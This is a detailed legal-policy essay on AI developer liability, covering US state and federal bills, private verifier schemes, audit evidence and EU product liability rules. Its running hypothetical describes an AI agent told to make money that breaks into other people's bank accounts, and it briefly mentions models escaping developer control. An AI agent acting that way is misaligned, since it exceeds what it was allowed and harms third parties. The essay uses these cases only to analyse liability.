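Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Daily Herald reported him saying that the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" avoid accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later.

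From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, decides which capabilities are dangerous, reduces catastrophic risks and responds to incidents. It must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. As with SB 3444, the developer chooses its own risk thresholds.

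The main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor can see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and must get the same fee whatever it finds. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and how well the developer's internal controls work. The audit can show that a developer ignored its own framework, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

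Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for such companies. In the earlier hypothetical example, following a checklist costs $2 million a year, so a $1 million penalty alone would not make following it worthwhile. Lawsuits by injured people could therefore add a good deal of pressure.

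SB 315 doesn't create a new right to sue over violations. But under section 30, the act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Someone injured by an AI model can therefore still sue for negligence, and complying with the act is not a defence. The developer can offer its framework and audit reports as evidence of care, and the injured person can argue that the framework was too weak.

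In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person could probably use a developer's violation of its own framework as evidence, as claimants already do with internal company policies. The developer might argue that the violation is irrelevant because only the attorney general can enforce the act, but that argument seems weak, since the injured person would be relying on an existing right. It is less certain whether a court would treat the violation as negligence in itself.

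The act also creates records that could matter in lawsuits years later. A developer must publish a redacted version of each audit report and keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so lawyers will find it harder to spot patterns, as they did when the FDA kept some device reports private. But the exemption covers requests to the state, and doesn't by itself stop a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit.

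### The same answer in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in late 2025, impose similar duties without requiring audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only the attorney general can enforce each of the three laws and that none creates a private right to sue. An injured person therefore can't sue just because a developer missed a filing, but the lack of that right doesn't abolish claims for negligence or defective products.

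The "safe harbour" in all three laws is much narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only safety duties and not compensation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, it lets a developer satisfy the state's rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard.

### The RISE Act would protect developers and leave professionals exposed

Several federal proposals would change this position, though they differ in how far they have got and how much is known about them:

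| Proposal | Status | Effect of compliance in an injury lawsuit | Would state injury claims survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025, in committee | Complete defence, with express preemption | Only in limited cases, such as recklessness or fraud |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | Under negotiation, no text published by mid-September 2026 | Not settled | Depends on how it overrides state AI laws |
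| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft from October 2026 | Not known | Yes, since it aims to make suing easier |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026, under revision | No known defence to damages | Unclear for damages; it would restrict court orders suspending a model |

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, is the most detailed attempt to exchange disclosure for immunity. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it to protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment.

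A developer would have to publish two documents before deploying a product and keep them up to date. A model card would describe the product's training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. A model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including hidden system prompts and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and appropriate uses.

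In return, the developer would be immune from liability for the product's errors unless it acted recklessly or wilfully. The bill would expressly displace state claims covered by the immunity, but not claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or harm outside professional use.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to check drug doses, and the model card discloses that it often miscalculates doses for young children. The developer could fix this cheaply but doesn't. If a child is injured, the parents could not sue the developer for negligence, though they could sue the doctor for ignoring the warning. That might be fair if the doctor was in the best position to prevent the injury. But disclosure leaves the defect in place, and some doctors will miss the warning. If nobody had documented the error and the doctor reasonably trusted the system, the parents might have nobody to sue.

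Unlike SB 3444, the bill partly deals with risks that appear after release. A developer that discovers an important new type of failure has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm caused by the delay. But if it discovers the dosing error on 1 March and a child is injured on 15 March, it is still immune unless waiting was reckless.

The RISE Act would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists its status as in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill therefore gives developers no protection.

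### A federal duty of care with an uncertain effect on lawsuits

By September 2026, Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat, were negotiating a different type of bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

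According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The senators called this a "duty of care", but unlike the duty in a negligence case, it might be enforceable only by the government. If so, the secretary's view of a developer's precautions could be useful evidence for either side in an injury lawsuit, but it would not decide the case unless the statute gave it that effect.

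The wording of the preemption clause could matter more. If it displaced only state laws that specifically regulate AI, it would override most or all of SB 315 but not ordinary negligence claims, because negligence law applies to everyone. If it displaced all state "requirements" about AI safety, developers could argue that a jury's verdict is a requirement too, as Medtronic successfully did in *Riegel*. A clause like the one in the car safety statute, which preserves liability for compliant manufacturers, would help avoid that result, although *Geier* showed that it wouldn't remove every conflict.

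### Proposals to make suing easier

By October 2026 several politicians wanted more liability for AI developers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration's support for using legal liability to enforce AI safety. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). SB 3444 would have protected some developers from liability for the same type of incident if the damage was large enough.

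On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help people like the account-holders, who never agreed to use the model that harmed them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the draft as legislation to help injured people claim damages. Neither article mentions a defence for developers that follow a checklist.

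Trahan had already worked on a federal checklist with Representative Jay Obernolte. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), their June draft would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, or face penalties. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the CLAIM Act, and left ordinary injury claims in place, developers would face both a compulsory checklist and a stronger threat of lawsuits, the combination that Shavell's model supports.

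### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had its own proposal, which *Politico* published on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had turned its policy ideas into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine frontier developers and their models. If the evaluators found a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.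 The department could then block the model only by persuading a federal judge.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify their own competence and for requiring the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, though it exempts state child safety laws and some others. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

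That last restriction doesn't cover compensation. A judge in Illinois might be unable to stop a developer from offering the model that hacked into bank accounts, but still be able to order the developer to repay the account-holders. Whether the account-holders could sue would depend on the final preemption clause. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Cimino conceded that the existing language was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to revise it.

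### Is disclosure worth the immunity?

Published safety documents can help courts decide what reasonable care requires. Suppose four of five large developers publish protocols that stop their agents from logging in to accounts the user doesn't own. The fifth would struggle to convince a jury that this precaution was impractical. Publication also lets developers copy each other's best methods without waiting for a lawsuit.

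If publishing a protocol brings immunity, the comparison loses much of its legal force. The jury would decide only whether the fifth developer had been reckless, not whether it had been negligent. The RISE Act would still involve some comparison, because a developer's model card must be at least as rigorous as those of its peers. But that rule concerns how thoroughly a developer describes its product and safeguards, so a developer could meet it by describing a dangerous product in great detail.

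In the earlier invented example, a developer that expects to pay for half the harm takes both safety steps under ordinary negligence. If the developer could instead get immunity by spending $1 million a year on documents that don't reduce the risk, it could drop both steps. Its yearly cost would then fall from $5 million to $1 million, while society's would rise from $9 million to $21 million.

This case is pessimistic, because writing the documents might reveal risks that the developer then fixes, and poor test results might drive customers away. A developer that knew about a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss and did nothing might also be reckless. However, that gives the developer a reason not to estimate the risk too carefully, even though a safety protocol is meant to encourage careful estimates.

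SB 3444 alone would probably not have changed developers' behaviour this much, because Illinois, like Michigan, has only about 4% of the US population. Federal immunity would matter far more because it would also apply to victims in other states.

A shield might still be justified if, as in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, the fear of lawsuits were keeping useful products off the market. Supporters can also argue that documents published before an accident are worth more than a verdict afterwards, but states can require publication without granting immunity. California, New York and Illinois all chose to require safety documents without protecting developers from injury claims. Developers generally offer the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard.

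SB 3444 would therefore have given up negligence claims in exchange for information that the state could simply require. The RISE Act would give the public more information, because system prompts and raters' instructions would reveal things that the Illinois law doesn't make developers publish. But Congress could also require those documents and let injured people use them in court.

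## Protection in exchange for certification by private verifiers

SB 3444 and the RISE Act would have let developers earn protection by publishing documents that nobody had to approve. Under another proposal, the government would license private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations, to assess AI systems. A developer would choose a verifier and receive a certificate if it met the verifier's safety standards. The certificate would give the developer some protection from lawsuits while it lasted. The verifier would keep checking and would withdraw the certificate if the developer fell short.

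### Ball's proposal

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) set out a detailed version of this exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several competing verifiers, inspect them periodically and decide whether to renew their licences. Each verifier would audit the developers it certified once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

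Ball limits the protection to misuse because AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity supply. If someone commits fraud by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. People also use intelligence in nearly everything they do, so it is hard to name a misuse that a developer could not have foreseen. But if a developer's own model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue the developer.

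The bank-account case falls between these examples. The user only told the model to make money, which hardly counts as misuse, so the account-holders could probably still sue. The developer might argue that giving such a vague instruction to a powerful agent was itself misuse.

The comparison with phone companies also has limits. Ball lists safeguards that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for, including monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate. These two safeguards reduce misuse, and liability for misuse gives developers a reason to pay for them.

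Ball also describes milder versions. Full protection could stop at, say, $500 million of property damage, and above that developers would get only a presumption of reasonable care. Or that presumption could replace full protection and apply to all tort claims, though some developers might then choose not to join.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent verifier's licence. All of that verifier's clients would then lose their protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid verifiers that certify careless companies.

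Whether this works depends on what the developers lose. Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example expects to pay for half the harm it carelessly causes, and all of that harm comes from misuse. A strict verifier requires both safety steps, which cost $5 million a year. A lenient one requires only the $2 million checklist, so choosing it saves the developer $3 million a year.

With the checklist alone, a developer might have a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion accident. If five such developers share the lenient verifier, there is about a 5% chance that at least one has an accident. Suppose the commission then revokes the verifier's licence, and all five spend a year without protection. Each would expect to pay $5 million in damages that year. A 5% chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $250,000, far less than the $3 million saving.

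The threat would be much stronger if revocation also removed protection for the accident that prompted it. A developer using the lenient verifier would then expect to pay at least $7 million a year, as under ordinary negligence, and would do better with the strict one. Ball doesn't say whether revocation would apply retroactively. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that certified most of the industry.

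### How California's bill lost its shield

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered much broader protection than Ball proposed. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), Fathom thought that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as verifiers.

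| Version | Who would approve verifiers | Legal effect of certification or an audit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No protection listed |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
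| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The first version of the bill covered every claim for injury or property damage caused by a certified system, whether or not anyone had misused it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought it would protect companies that used certified systems as well as those that built them. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. In this example, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could make any harm look intentional.

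Supervision of the verifiers was also weak. The attorney general had to approve at least one verifier, could not modify a verifier's plan for certifying systems, and would rely on verifiers to audit their own independence.

Both business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already give a company credit for meeting good standards, so the defence would matter mainly when the standards were inadequate. The earlier hypothetical example led to much the same conclusion.

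In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of care. The presumption in the bill's May version, described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), protected only developers. An injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Like other such presumptions, it might have made little difference in a negligence case.

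By January, even that was gone from the list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade group, now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". In July the bill's author accepted a new clause on evidence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

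Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has until 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers. The framework is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office stresses in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

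The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This is close to how California already treats evidence of compliance. The provision may make judges less willing to exclude an audit, but an audit can help either side. For example, if it found that the model sometimes logged in to other people's accounts, account-holders suing the developer would want the jury to see it.

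The final law also omits a useful idea from the summer version of the bill, which had one standard for meeting the state's legal requirements and an "advanced" one for systems that went substantially beyond them. The advanced standard would have given developers some recognition for taking further steps, without taking away anyone's right to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could write good standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

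### Virginia ordered a study

Virginia has not created a licensing system for AI verifiers, although some accounts say it has. The act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only directs a legislative commission to study the feasibility and cost of such a system and to report by 1 November 2026.

The confusion may come from an earlier bill that would have created one. Under a January draft of the Virginia Senate's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), the state's information technology agency would have licensed verifiers for particular risks. Applicants would have had to define an acceptable level of each risk, propose ways to measure it and set targets. That is more demanding than a process checklist with no pass mark, although each verifier would have proposed its own pass mark.

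The agency would also have had to revoke a verifier's licence if a system the verifier had approved caused the type of material harm the verifier was supposed to prevent, unless the agency let it correct the problem. The draft gave developers no protection from lawsuits and did not require them to use a verifier.

TechNet also mentioned a proposal for verifiers in Ohio's HB 628 and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5, and warned that developers could face conflicting best practices. In Congress, the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. This would have been mandatory, like the annual audits in Illinois's SB 315, rather than something developers choose to do in exchange for immunity.

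### What private verifiers could do better

A legislature can take years to change a statute, while developers may change a model every week. Private verifiers could update their tests much faster. They could also pay enough to attract experts and could specialise, for example in medical systems or models that anyone can download. Ball expects verifiers to use AI to write tests and monitor developers, and thinks competition would show which methods work best.

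A company may leave trade secrets and security details out of its published safety protocol, but a verifier bound by confidentiality can read the full version, interview staff and repeat the company's tests. A verifier that works with several developers might also spread good safety methods among them. Developers may avoid sharing these methods directly for fear of breaking competition law.

These are good reasons to have verifiers, but not necessarily to give their clients immunity, since customers, insurers and government buyers could also ask for certificates. Ball adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half the money reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That is a better argument for a compensation fund than for immunity, which on its own leaves some victims with nothing.

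The main danger is that the developer picks and pays its verifier. Immunity makes this worse, because a certificate from the most lenient licensed verifier protects the developer as much as one from the strictest. If a certificate is only evidence, the injured person can show the jury how little the verifier checked. In the earlier example, the developer that expects to pay for half the harm would then still take both steps, because a weak certificate would not end its liability.

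### What happened when factories paid their auditors

The best evidence on this danger comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain heavily polluting factories had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

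Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, nevertheless found that factories often paid less for an audit than a proper one would have cost. This suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the factories in each region to a new system with four changes:

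- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work
- independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements without warning
- from the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

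The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the usual variation between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported their pollution accurately.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI audits would be harder to check than pollution audits, because a second examiner can measure the same chimney again, while two examiners may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe.

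AI verifiers could also be more tempted to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat were. A favourable audit there helped a factory avoid fines or closure, whereas a certificate under the first version of SB 813 would have protected a developer from almost every injury claim.

California's final law bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes its verifier's findings can still choose another the next year. The law requires verifiers to manage conflicts of interest, and the state must set procedures for suspending them. But it doesn't require random assignment, payment from a central fund or surprise checks on their work. These gaps matter less than they would have under the bill's first version, because a certificate no longer blocks a lawsuit.

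### How much an audit can show

Audits also differ greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, so that people who rely on an audit know what it could have missed:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months | One system, with a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
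| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Internal records, staff interviews and repeats of some company tests | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Very little, if the methods work |

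They recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment. At the third level, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors.

A law that rewarded any licensed audit would give a few weeks of testing the same legal weight as years of close supervision. An auditor at the first level largely relies on what the company says, so immunity based on such an audit could protect a developer from claims over problems it had hidden from the auditor. Even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the system. The first version of SB 813 would have protected a developer as long as the system was certified at the time of the injury, even if the certificate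 no longer described the system accurately.

### Safe harbours for people who find faults

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for auditors and researchers, not for developers. An auditor may fear that a company will sue over an unfavourable report, and a researcher may fear losing access to a model for testing its weaknesses. The safe harbours would protect both if they acted in good faith and followed recognised practices, such as responsibly disclosing what they found. The paper warns against leaving a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit covered.

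The paper takes no firm position on shielding developers from liability, but argues that any shield should be very narrow. It says the case for one is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented. Ball's proposal is broader because it would also cover misuse that a developer carelessly failed to prevent. (Ball is one of the paper's many listed authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.) The paper argues that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

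A state can also encourage developers to report and fix their faults by reducing its own penalties for those that do. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent sometimes logs in to other people's accounts, which carries a $1 million fine. If the state has only a 20% chance of finding out, staying silent costs the developer an expected $200,000. Cutting the fine to $100,000 for developers that come forward makes reporting cheaper, and anyone the agent has already harmed can still sue. Immunity from lawsuits might also lead the developer to report, but the people harmed would lose their claims.

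The developer might still worry that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit. But hiding a known fault is also risky, because if the agent later empties someone's account, proof that the developer knew and kept quiet could support punitive damages, as it did against DaimlerChrysler in *Flax*.

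## The European Union: conformity for market access, liability for harm

California's new law makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit but not decisive. The European Union reaches a similar result through two laws. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, controls which AI systems companies may sell and gives developers that follow certain standards an easier way to satisfy regulators. Following those standards is not a defence under the revised Product Liability Directive, which determines who pays when a product injures someone.

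### What a harmonised standard proves

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight, and make their systems accurate, robust and secure. The act describes these requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests the standards from two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. It then reviews each standard and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal.

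Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law presumes that a system meeting a listed standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not comply. A developer can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way, without the presumption.

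This presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act, not whether a product is defective or its developer was careless. According to the act's ninth recital, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people's rights to compensation under EU product liability law remain "unaffected and fully applicable".

### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and another in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI used for sensitive tasks, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

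Only one standard, EN 18286, is ready so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, and the Commission listed it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 is a process checklist that covers how an organisation manages quality rather than how safely its AI system performs.

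Even the presumption's effect on regulators is not entirely clear. Article 40 ties the presumption for high-risk systems to one section of the act, but the duty to have a quality-management system is in the next section, so on a literal reading the presumption doesn't cover that duty. ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute, because the European Commission considers its goals and definitions inconsistent with the act's requirements.

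Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for writing these standards. The ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Justice Donohue had raised a similar concern about the American ladder standard, which manufacturers and suppliers had funded. An injured person could use such concerns to argue that a court should give a standard little weight.

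The act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and enforcement began in August 2026. By October the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed as a way to show compliance. But the European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and provide no presumption of conformity. A regulator can therefore consider a developer's use of the code, but does not have to disprove compliance.

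The Illinois bill SB 3444 would have given the EU's safety requirements more legal weight than they have in Europe, by offering immunity to some developers that agreed to be bound by them. In Europe, following the code gives a developer no immunity from injury claims.

### When a product counts as defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that first go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The original text of the new directive said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026. There may still be disputes over which directive covers AI systems that launched before the change but that updates have since greatly altered.

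Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive lists software as a product, while in the United States it remains unsettled whether software is one. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's 13th recital treats AI developers as manufacturers. If a defective AI model makes someone else's product defective, the injured person can generally sue both the model's developer and the product's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative.

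A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, the effects of other connected products, and relevant safety requirements. Meeting a standard is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence that a product isn't defective. The test may be closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, since a judge deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect may well ask what else the manufacturer could have done.

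Breaking a safety rule affects liability more than following one does. If the injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that complied gets no equivalent presumption in its favor. Section 4 of the American products Restatement has a similar imbalance.

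To trigger the presumption of defect, an injured person has to show a breach of the legal requirement that a harmonised standard supports. A breach of the standard itself is not enough, because the standards are voluntary. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, so people injured by AI cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption until those requirements apply, though they can still rely on other safety laws.

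### Obeying the law, unknown dangers and updates

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". If a law required self-driving shuttles to hand control to a passenger whenever a sensor failed, and a sudden handover caused a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the law had forced it to build the feature that caused the harm. Showing only that the shuttle complied with the law would not be enough. American courts protected makers of generic medicines on similar grounds, because they could not change their labels. A voluntary standard or code would not normally qualify.

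Another defence applies if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This depends on the knowledge that existed, not on what the developer knew or what its checklist covered. If researchers had already published a way to trick AI agents into leaking passwords, a developer that had never read their work could not rely on this defence.

It is less clear how the defence applies to unpredictable AI behaviour. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. The injured person could reply that everyone knew such models sometimes fail in unexpected ways, and that this tendency was the defect. The outcome may depend on how narrowly a court defines the defect.

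Member states can also restrict this defence. They may keep existing rules that hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, or introduce new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

For most products, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Parliament and Council removed that protection for defects caused by software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if the cause is still within the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers will therefore usually remain responsible for changes to the model and for dangers that become discoverable while it retains control.

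A product isn't defective just because a better version appears later, so a developer can improve its system without admitting that the old one was unsafe. But under the rules on control, a company that gives up its ability to update a product may reduce its liability for later problems, even though users would be safer if it kept fixing the product.

### Software that meets every standard and still injures someone

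Suppose that in 2029 a company sells AI software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The software meets every harmonised standard and passes the required assessments. The company then releases an update that lets it work with a new blood-sugar sensor. The software occasionally misreads the sensor, and one patient receives far too much insulin and suffers a brain injury. None of the tests in the standards involved that sensor.

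Under the AI Act, regulators would have to presume that the software met the requirements those standards covered. The company could keep selling it unless regulators showed otherwise or used other powers to stop sales. The patient could still argue that the company had broken the act's accuracy requirement, especially if the standards did not cover new sensors. If she proved the breach, the court would presume that the software was defective.

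She might not need to prove it, because the court must also presume a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. A large overdose might qualify. The court would then presume that the defect caused her injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm.

The company would probably have to pay, because it would have trouble finding a defence. The software's misreading of the sensor did not result from a legal requirement, testing could have revealed the problem, and the company controlled the update. The company might escape liability if nobody could have discovered the fault with the knowledge available, but not in a country that had excluded that defence for such products.

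| | EU product directive | Ordinary US negligence | US law making compliance a complete defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the patient prove carelessness? | No | Yes | Proving it would not help if the company complied |
| Effect of meeting the standards | Evidence that the software was safe | Evidence that the company was careful | Defeats the claim |
| Likely result | The patient wins | Depends on whether reasonable care required testing the sensor | The company wins |

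An American patient could also bring a strict liability claim if the court treated the software as a product. But if the FDA had given that version premarket approval, *Riegel* would bar most claims over its design.

The directive forbids national laws and contracts from excluding or limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. European countries therefore cannot create an immunity like the one in Michigan's drug law for claims under the directive.

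Under the directive, a court cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability on the grounds that someone other than the victim contributed to the accident. In the US Tesla Autopilot case, by contrast, Tesla owed only about a third of the compensation because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Under the EU rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have to pay the victims' full losses and then try to recover some of the money from the driver.

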